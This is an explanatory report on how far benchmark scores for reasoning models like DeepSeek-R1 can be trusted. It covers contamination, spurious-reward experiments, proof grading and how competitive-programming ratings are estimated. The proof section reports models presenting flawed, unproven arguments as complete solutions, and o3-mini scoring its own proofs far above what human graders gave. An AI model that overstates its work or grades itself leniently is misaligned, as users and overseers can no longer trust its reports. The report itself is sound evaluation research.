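Careful averaging does not correct a baseline score that is too low. In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Several made surprising claims, such as large gains from training on a single example or from rewarding a model for its own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' scores for the models before reinforcement learning with scores for the same models from their makers or from standardised tests. For most of the papers, these other scores were far higher than the reported baseline, and for quite a few they were also higher than the paper's score for the trained model.

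A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it puts the answer in the wrong format, runs out of tokens or is sampled at an unsuitable temperature. Base models are especially prone to this. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to finish within the token limit and give its answer in the format the marking program accepts. This raises the score, but a better prompt or a higher token limit might have had the same effect without training.

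*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 by 28.8 points when rewarded for correct answers and by 21.4 when rewarded at random, from a baseline of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before training. If the trained models' scores are right, the higher baseline reduces the gain from correct rewards to about 14 points and the gain from random rewards to about 6.

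Chandak and colleagues based this recalculation on published numbers and did not test the trained models themselves. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too, so the original gains could still be accurate. It would probably help the trained models less, because they had already learned the format, but only testing the models before and after training in the same setup could show how large the gains were. As far as Chandak and colleagues knew, the developers had not released the trained models. Their analysis therefore shows that the evidence for these gains was poor, not that the gains were zero. It is also not independent of the Sober Look study, since Prabhu worked on both and the analysis used that study's scores.

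*Spurious Rewards* reports another limitation of its random-reward result. Rewards that worked for Qwen models often failed for Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claims about single examples and inaccurate rewards, and attributed the conflicting conclusions to how well a model is matched to its task.

### What this means for R1

R1's lead over chat models is much too large for these objections to explain. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Even using the larger standard errors for a single attempt, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 70.5-point gap is nearly eight times as large. DeepSeek-V3 is a stricter comparison because it shares R1's base model, but R1's lead of 40.6 points over it is still about 3.5 standard errors.

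The baseline criticism applies more to R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9%. The 15.6% score comes from a base model that had not learned to answer in DeepSeek's template, so some of the early rise may come from learning the format. The rise is still nearly 39 points if V3's 39.2% is used as the baseline.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test R1 itself, which is hundreds of times larger than the models in their study. Re-tests of the distilled models give some indirect support for DeepSeek's testing. DeepSeek reported 55.5% on AIME 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the two re-tests found 52.3% and 53.2%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek reported 72.6%, and Tu and colleagues found 69.1%. These re-test scores were 2.3 to 3.5 points lower than DeepSeek's, while Open-RS3 lost 16 points.

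### Reporting practice since then

Hochlehnert and colleagues asked researchers to run small tests at least ten times and report the average and standard deviation. They also recommended using the correct chat template, a generous token limit and marking software that recognises equivalent answers, and releasing the code, prompts and outputs. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release the trained weights and the model's answer to each question. Tu and colleagues recommended giving the baseline and the trained model the same number of attempts and including at least one test free of contamination.

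Sober Look recommends choosing the best temperature for each model. This is fair if researchers choose it using problems that aren't in the test. If they try 11 temperatures on the AIME and report the best result, part of the improvement will be luck.

Papers from 2026 follow the advice unevenly. They most often follow the rule to average over repeated attempts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) averages ten runs on each AIME, and Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, generate 50 answers per problem and report standard errors. *Re²* (2026) gives a significance test for its average improvement over a rival method. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) averages five seeds but states only that standard deviations will be added later. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, cite the Sober Look study on how sensitive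 scores are to settings, but still rank models' accuracy by a single greedy answer to each question.

Fewer papers deal with data noise. *TGRL* (2026) repeats a 16-attempt test with five seeds and presents the small standard deviations as evidence that its improvements are reproducible. But every repetition uses the same 30 problems, so the deviations don't measure data noise. *CircuitLens* (2026) sensibly leaves AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 out of its main analysis because they have too few problems.

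Another problem is the choice of checkpoint. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports the checkpoint that scores highest on the same benchmarks it uses for evaluation. Doing this for every method makes the comparison more even, but it still inflates the scores, because the highest of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. In an example from Robert and Qader's *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the best checkpoint scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 and the final one scored 41.1%.

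Repeating a test also cannot show how much training depends on chance. This matters little for R1's score, which describes one particular model, but a great deal for a claim that one training method is better than another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and the results differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change it made to the data or method.

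In other cases, results vary much less between training runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three training runs on programming problems was at most half a point for models with 32 billion parameters and about a point for models with 7 billion. Researchers can't know in advance how much their own results will vary, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises against claiming a 2-point gain in accuracy from a single training run. Repeating the training costs far more than repeating the test, which is probably why many papers still rely on one run.

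## Contaminated and new mathematics problems

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model may do well on a contaminated test because it has memorized the answers, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it will solve new problems. R1's best-known mathematics scores are on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and both sets of problems were online before DeepSeek finished collecting its training text.

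An exact copy of the AIME problem about *b*-eautiful numbers from the start of this report would be a web page with the original wording and the answer, 211. A paraphrase might rename the numbers or translate the question into Chinese, but the answer would still be 211. A model that has read hundreds of solutions about digits in unusual bases has learned something useful, much as a student does from past papers, and this familiarity with the type of problem is not contamination.

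The line is harder to draw when only a number changes. Suppose the problem asked for more than five *b*-eautiful numbers instead of more than ten. By the same argument, *b* − 1 needs three different prime factors instead of four, so its smallest value is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and the answer is 31. A model that has memorised only "211" will get this wrong, but one that has memorised the solution could adapt it. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to tests built by altering old problems, and use problems from new competitions instead.

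### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek removed any text from its training data that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or its reference solution. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this removed about six million mathematics texts from the base model's training data. DeepSeek applied the same filter to the later training stages, where it also used only mathematics problems from competitions before 2023.

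The six million figure counts pages that matched the filter, not leaked problems. Many AIME questions end with "where *m* and *n* are relatively prime positive integers. Find *m* + *n*", a phrase long enough to trigger the filter by itself. If one test question contains that phrase, the filter removes every page that uses it, including pages about other problems.

The filter also misses some copies, because a reworded or translated problem may not share ten consecutive words with the original. DeepSeek acknowledges this and says that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated. These include MATH-500, whose problems date from 2021. AIME 2024 is slightly too recent for DeepSeek's warning to cover, but it carries the same risk because the base model's training text runs to July 2024, about five months after the contest.

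A test can also influence a model through its developers' decisions. In early experiments, DeepSeek used the AIME as its main validation set to judge whether a training method was working. Balunovic and colleagues count this kind of selection as contamination too, because it favours methods that happen to suit the test, even though it puts no answers into the model. No text filter can prevent it.

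### Contests after the training data

The best check for contamination is to test a model on problems that did not exist when it was trained. DeepSeek did this with two American contests, the AMC 12 and the AIME. The AMC 12 is a 25-question multiple-choice paper, and high scorers go on to the AIME. The 2024 AMC 12 was held in November, after the cutoff for the base model's training text, and AIME 2025 was held in February 2025, after DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

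| | AMC 12 2024 (of 150) | AIME 2025 (of 15) | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 141.0 | 12.0 | 261.0 |
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 | 256.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 131.3 |
| Average human participant | 61.7 | 6.2 | 123.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 | 104.0 |

The qualifying index for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score. Students needed 251.5 to qualify, and R1 scored higher.

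R1 solved 75% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem. DeepSeek's score is out of 15 and its link leads to only one of the year's two AIME papers, so the test was probably half the usual size. A 75% score on 15 problems has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. These results therefore do not show that either model was better, or that R1 did worse than on AIME 2024, where it scored 79.8%.

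The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is more informative. R1's lead over V3 grew from 41 points on AIME 2024 to 53 points on AIME 2025, but it should have shrunk on the new problems if it had come mainly from remembered answers. R1 also scored 78.8% to V3's 43.2% on the Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024, another contest later than the training text.

DeepSeek found the same pattern in a much smaller model. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own chat version scored 7.9% and 4.6%, so the lead was about 14 points on both tests.

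### MathArena

Even new contests can include problems similar to old ones. Using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online. These were mostly easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. This seems right for R1. Even if four of R1's 15 problems had near-copies and it solved all four from memory, it would still have solved 66% of the others.

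MathArena tests models within hours or days of a contest, with four attempts per problem and no majority voting. By the time of the paper, it had covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for difficulty. If a student would get the same rank with a score of 10 one year and 9 the next, a model's score should drop by about the same amount.

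Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, exceeded its predicted score by the most, about 40 points. The gaps between the two years were much smaller on the HMMT, a less famous contest that Harvard and MIT students organise.

Balunovic and colleagues attribute the excess in AIME 2024 scores to contamination. Developers who tuned their models on AIME 2024 could have produced some of it without any leaked problems, and the problems that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The comparison is better evidence that AIME 2024 scores were too high than that contamination was the cause. The reasoning models' ability still seems to have been real, since they did well on all the new contests, whereas models released before September 2024 scored below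 10% on HMMT 2025.

### Two studies of Qwen models

The evidence of memorisation is most direct for the Qwen models, which many researchers used in reinforcement learning experiments. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a test problem and let them continue. In one example the prompt was "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question.

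The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The last test and AIME 2025 both came out after the Qwen model, and Qwen could complete none of their problems from shorter prompts, so it is very unlikely that Qwen was simply good at guessing how questions end. Guessing does matter when the prompt is longer. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 16.7% of the problems exactly and Llama completed 10%, although neither model could have seen them. Old tests are not always contaminated, as Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, shows.

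Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. It could probably have solved some of these without remembering them, so this figure does not show how much of its score comes from memory. But MATH-500 cannot measure how well this model solves unfamiliar problems.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with GRPO for 300 steps, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse ones. The random reward gave each answer a 50% chance of scoring 1, regardless of its content. The incorrect reward gave a score of 1 only to answers that matched a particular wrong answer.

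| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

As explained in the previous section, these gains are probably inflated, and rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for Llama and OLMo models. The pattern is still strange, since a random reward carries no information about mathematics. Such rewards also raised Qwen's scores much less on new problems. Random and incorrect rewards each raised its AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025 the weak and spurious rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

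### How a random reward can raise a score

Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so their effects should cancel out, but GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change the model prevents this. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further increases stop but decreases continue. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, further decreases stop but increases continue. Both effects pull the probability back towards its old value.

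Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so nothing lowers it. It can still fall below its lower limit of 68%, and then the updates raise it. Overall, this makes tokens that were already very likely even more likely. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues also attribute the gains to this bias. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's probabilities are.

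The two groups disagree about what the training strengthens. Wu and colleagues think it mainly strengthens recall of memorised answers. Shao and colleagues emphasise the model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training raised the share of answers containing code to above 90%.

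Using code more often can explain only part of the gain. If every answer had contained code and the success rate of such answers had stayed at 60.9%, the overall score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from the random reward. The answers with code must also have become more accurate, or the training must have helped in some other way, such as teaching the model to put its answer in the box.

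To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement. Assigning rewards at random produced small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explained the earlier gains.

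That conclusion is probably right for much of the MATH-500 gain, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Long sums with decimal answers are very different from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues had to use a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with such sums. The sharp drop in gains from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 is better evidence because both exams use the same kind of problem, though with only 30 problems a year, much of the drop could be due to chance.

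A later paper, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), looks for the parts of the models that retrieve memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But learning the answer format can also cause this change, so the change alone doesn't show that the question was leaked.

### Whether this applies to R1

Neither study tested R1 or its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Alibaba and DeepSeek collected their training data separately, so Qwen's memorization of MATH-500 is not evidence that V3-Base has the same problem or that DeepSeek's filter worked. Anyone with enough hardware could run the partial-problem test on V3-Base, because DeepSeek published its weights.

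R1's training also differed because DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers to reasoning questions. The random-reward result does not imply that such rewards have no benefit. Shao and colleagues found that they improved OLMo and had a clear advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025. The GRPO bias that made Qwen's already likely choices more likely could hardly have arisen in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, because DeepSeek set the limit at 10 instead of 0.2. A token could therefore become 11 times as likely before the limit had any effect, and there was effectively no lower limit.

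The findings do apply to some of R1's distilled models. DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter version on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems. That version's 92.8% on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence of its ability. R1's own 97.3% deserves some caution because the test is old. R1's results on AIME 2025 and AMC 12 are much better evidence that it could solve unfamiliar competition problems.

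### Answers and proofs

A correct final answer does not require a correct argument. Guessing from a pattern often works on a test of final answers, but a proof has to cover every case and justify each step. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. Someone who tried the first 20 cases might conclude that it always does, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

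The USAMO asks for proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 contest, beginning within hours of the problems' release. Several of the researchers also worked on MathArena. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges, all former national olympiad team members or finalists in team selection, marked the solutions, with two judges for each problem. A complete proof earned 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and significant progress earned partial credit.

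Petrov and colleagues also had language models mark the same solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct proof.

| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| R1 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

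The original R1's AMC and AIME scores were high enough to qualify for this contest, but it earned less than 5% of the points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, o1-pro and o3-mini did no better. The most common faults were unjustified steps and false reasoning. Models often checked a few small cases and generalized from them without proof, and they almost always presented the problem as solved.

Some errors seem to come from training on final answers. QwQ correctly found that the solution to one problem was all even numbers, but then put only 2 in a box, as if the question required a single value. The automatic judges' scores in the table show why DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning. o3-mini gave its own solutions more than 20 times as many points as human graders did, and it rated the original R1 slightly above the much better May version.

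USAMO problems require proofs and are also harder than AIME problems, so the models with low scores might have failed even if the judges had wanted only a number. It is unclear how much of the May version's improvement came from better reasoning. That version appeared about two months after the contest, when solutions were already online, and the judges knew more about which model they were marking. It earned nearly all its points on the two easiest problems.

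In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest between national teams. Both reported 35 points out of 42, with full marks on five of the six problems. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think. IMO coordinators marked its proofs using the same criteria as for students. OpenAI used an experimental model and had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs, and they had to agree on each score.

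Google DeepMind's result is more reliable than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not choose its judges. But OpenAI published its model's proofs, so other mathematicians could check them for mistakes.

Publicly released models did much worse when MathArena tested them on the same problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did best with 16 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. For each answer, the model generated 32 proofs and compared them in a knockout tournament to pick one. A judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this step. The companies' results therefore came from stronger systems than customers could use, and neither company disclosed how much computation its system had needed.

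### After the AIME

The AIME no longer distinguishes between the leading models. By autumn 2025, GPT-5 had averaged 95% on AIME 2025 and five other models on MathArena had scored 90% or more. The top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. A five-point lead is a difference of one and a half problems. Balunovic and colleagues expected contests with numerical answers to stop being useful for testing the best models, possibly as early as 2026. Researchers still use the AIME to test small models, including in many of the 2026 papers in the previous section.

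Evaluators have moved to harder problems and to proofs. MathArena added recent problems from Project Euler, a website where solvers usually need to write a program, and GPT-5 solved 55% of them with code. FrontierMath covers research-level mathematics, but its problems still require a final answer rather than a proof. Evaluators can check proofs with human judges or with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how one such program, Lean, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work by hand. But the proof must be written in Lean's own language, and a small mistake can invalidate an otherwise good argument. Petrov and colleagues gave this as a reason for using human judges in 2025.

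AI systems now also solve problems whose answers nobody knew. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

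There was no published proof for Claude to memorize, so contamination in the usual sense cannot explain this result. But the result does not show what the model can do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A single solved problem also gives no success rate, so evaluators still need sets of new problems, with the failures counted, to compare models.

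## Scores for coding

Reports on R1 used "coding" for three different abilities: solving contest puzzles (Codeforces), writing short programs for recent and mostly easier problems (LiveCodeBench), and repairing large existing programs (SWE-bench Verified). *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for all three.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | 717 | 1134 | 2029 |
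| LiveCodeBench | 38.9% | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.8% | 42.0% | 49.2% |

Of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, did worst on programming contest problems and best at software repair. R1's contest rating was nearly 900 points higher than V3's, but its software repair rate was only 7 percentage points higher.

### How testers estimate a rating

Codeforces rates its contestants with the Elo system, which comes from chess. It also rates each problem, so that a contestant with the same rating as the problem has a 50% chance of solving it. For a contestant rated *r* and a problem rated *d*,

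chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

A contestant therefore solves about 91% of problems rated 400 points lower and 9% of problems rated 400 points higher.

Testers can also use the formula to estimate a model's rating from the problems it solves. Suppose a model tries four problems, rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400, and solves two. The best estimate of its rating is the one at which its chances of solving each problem add up to two. At 1800 the chances are 97%, 76%, 24% and 3%, so the estimate is 1800. It would be the same whichever two problems the model solved, because it depends only on how many of the four were solved. Solving one more would raise the estimate to about 2215, so a rating based on a few problems is very uncertain.

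Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, rate models in roughly this way. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, start instead from the model's place in a contest and look for the rating *r* that satisfies

place = sum, over all human contestants, of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*r* − contestant's rating)/400))

Each term is the chance that one contestant finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of contestants who do. If a model comes 91st in a contest with 1,000 people who are all rated 1500, its rating is 1900, because at that rating each person has a 9.1% chance of beating it. OpenAI also calculated its model's contest score first, then its place, then its rating.

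A model's place in a contest depends on speed as well as skill, because contestants earn more points for solving a problem early. Quan and colleagues assume that a model submits its programs within the first minute. According to Zheng and colleagues, ignoring the time a person needs to type gives a model 200 to 300 extra points. A model can therefore get a high rating from its place without being able to solve half of the problems with that rating. When OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) raised this kind of doubt in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*. raoxj was unsure how to interpret the figure and found very little public detail about OpenAI's method.

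### Four testers compared

DeepSeek based R1's rating on ten second-division contests and had experts write the test cases that checked R1's programs. Second-division contests are for people with ratings up to about 2100. Quan and colleagues put the average rating of second-division problems at 1779, compared with 2533 for first-division problems.

OpenAI simulated contests with up to 10 submissions per problem and gave o1 a rating of 1673 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that these were first-division contests and that the simulation used each problem's full set of tests.

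Quan and colleagues at Alibaba tested models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024. A program submitted the models' solutions to Codeforces, with up to eight attempts per problem, so they were checked against the site's own test cases. Codeforces keeps these secret, so other testers have to write their own, which may accept a program that is wrong or too slow. About 30% of problems also have more than one correct output, and checking them requires a special program that other testers often cannot get.

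Zheng and colleagues, several of them olympiad medallists, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and student competitions. They captured each problem as soon as it appeared, so that no solutions were online yet. In their main results, each model had one attempt per problem.

| Model | DeepSeek's paper | OpenAI | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2029 | | | 1442 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1633 | | | 999 |
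| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | | | 557 |
| o1-mini | 1820 | | 1578 | |
| GPT-4o (May or November 2024 version) | 759 | 808 | 668 | 592 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | | 710 | 617 |

DeepSeek's test gave R1 a rating of 2029, while LiveCodeBench Pro rated it 587 points lower, at 1442. On second-division contests alone, the kind DeepSeek used, Zheng and colleagues rated it 1191. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2029 has a 92% chance of solving a problem rated 1600, compared with 9% for one rated 1191.

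Several differences in method could have contributed. DeepSeek generated 16 answers per problem and does not explain how it turned them into a rating. If the extra attempts counted in R1's favour, they could account for most of the difference, since allowing OpenAI's o4-mini ten attempts instead of one raised its rating from 1793 to 2334 in LiveCodeBench Pro. DeepSeek's test cases may also have been easier to pass. Contests may also have become harder for models in 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that three leading models' ratings fell sharply in the most recent contests. They suspect organisers had started choosing problems that are difficult for models, to deter cheating.

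All three DeepSeek models in the table have ratings about 600 points lower in LiveCodeBench Pro than in DeepSeek's test, whereas the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude are 100 to 170 points lower. DeepSeek's models may have seen some of the ten contests in DeepSeek's test during training, or GPT-4o and Claude may have solved so few problems in either test that their ratings could not fall much further. But R1's lead over V3 was nearly the same in both, at 895 points in DeepSeek's test and 885 in LiveCodeBench Pro. The evidence that reasoning training greatly improved contest programming is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rating.

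The comparison with the December version of o1, rated 2061, is less certain. Even the September version has two published ratings, OpenAI's 1673 and the 1843 that DeepSeek quoted in January. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests, so an average over ten contests has a standard error of roughly 95 to 160 points, much larger than R1's 32-point deficit. R1 also could not use tools, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to run and correct its own code before answering. OpenAI does not give the tool settings for each published rating.

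### Extra submissions at the informatics olympiad

An OpenAI experiment shows how much extra submissions can matter. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem is split into subtasks, and contestants keep their best result on each one. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on programming. It had the same limits as the students, ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem.

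The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask and had to choose which to submit. It wrote 256 random test inputs, ran all the programs on them and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the programs' results on the available tests. Grouping programs by their outputs allows something like a majority vote even when their code differs.

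| Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 (average) |
| 50 | By grouping and ranking | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection needed | 362.14 |

The score of 213 placed o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants, while 362.14 was just above the threshold for a gold medal. The same model wrote the programs for both scores. For the higher score, the olympiad's judging system picked out the best programs from 10,000 submissions, which makes the score similar to pass@*k*. Only the 213 is comparable with the students' results. Even with 10,000 submissions, the model fully solved only one of the six problems and earned the rest of its points through partial credit.

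Selection had a similar effect on Codeforces. Without it, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214. The total increase of 407 points is about as large as the difference between OpenAI's September rating for o1 and the rating of 2061 in DeepSeek's table.

OpenAI later tested o3 on the same olympiad problems. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate, which scored 395.64. o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For some problems, it wrote a simple, slow program that was easy to get right and compared that program's outputs with those of its fast solution.

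Elaborate selection still helps weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia system that also generates many programs and groups them by behaviour. Using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the system reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad problems within a limited number of submissions.

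### Easy, medium and hard problems

R1's LiveCodeBench score of 65.9% is an average over easy, medium and hard problems. R1 solved all the easy ones, 83.45% of the medium ones and 34.44% of the hard ones. R1-Zero had already solved 98% of the easy problems, 58.78% of the medium ones and 17.09% of the hard ones, so nearly all of R1's improvement over it came from medium and hard problems.

The other two tests also have easy, medium and hard levels, but the labels mean different things.

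| Test and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, R1 | 100% | 83.45% | 34.44% |
| CodeElo, o1-mini | 74.5% (rated below 1000) | 42.8% (1000 to 1299) | 11.7% (1300 and above) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, R1 | 56.3% (up to 2000) | 9.9% (2001 to 3000) | 0% (above 3000) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |

Many of CodeElo's hard problems would count as easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. Quan and colleagues did not test R1. Of the models they tested, only o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview solved more than about 1% of the hard problems.

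None of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved a hard problem. They treat this as evidence of a large gap between models and the best human programmers, but the models' ratings almost guarantee this result. The highest-rated model, o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116, and a contestant at that level has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. More than 99.9% of human participants cannot solve such problems either. The medium problems distinguish better between models, and o4-mini-high solved more than five times as many of them as R1.

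Olympiads give partial credit, so models can also reach medal thresholds without fully solving the hardest problems. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models' scores with the medal thresholds of past olympiads and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have earned five bronze medals and one silver.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted problems by the kind of thinking they require. R1's rating was nearly 1,400 points higher than V3's in combinatorics, where careful step-by-step derivation helps, and about 700 points higher on problems that use segment trees, a standard way of organising data. The gain was small in game theory, where a short program is usually enough once the contestant has spotted a pattern. A long chain of thought seems to help most with problems that break down into steps and least with those that depend on a single insight.

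The group's experts then compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm but 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. It also had 45 more programs that failed even the examples printed in the problem. People can run those examples before submitting, but o3-mini could not run code in this test.

### Repairing real software

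SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task gives the model a report of a fault that the project's developers have since fixed, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes every hidden test. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

R1 solved 36 more of the 500 software repair tasks than V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight more than R1. Claude's lead of 1.6 percentage points is not meaningful, because a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points. Claude, a chat model, was about as good at software repair as R1, a reasoning model, although R1's Codeforces rating was 1,300 points higher.

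DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, and said this was because slow tests had limited its use of reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1-Zero's training needed about 5.3 million marked answers. A program can check a numerical answer almost instantly, but checking a code fix means installing a project and running its tests. At one minute per answer, one machine would need about ten years to mark that many. Many machines can share the work, but each training step has to wait for its slowest tests. For later versions, DeepSeek planned to run the tests in parallel with training, or to fine-tune the model on successful fixes.

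Results from the intermediate versions of R1 partly support this explanation. R1-Zero scored 12.2% on Aider, the code-editing test, while V3 scored 49.6%, although R1-Zero was better at contest puzzles. Aider requires models to follow formatting instructions, which R1-Zero did poorly, so its low score may not reflect its programming alone. The fine-tuning on 800,000 samples, which included software engineering examples, raised R1's Aider score from 25.6% to 44.8% but its SWE-bench score by only one point.

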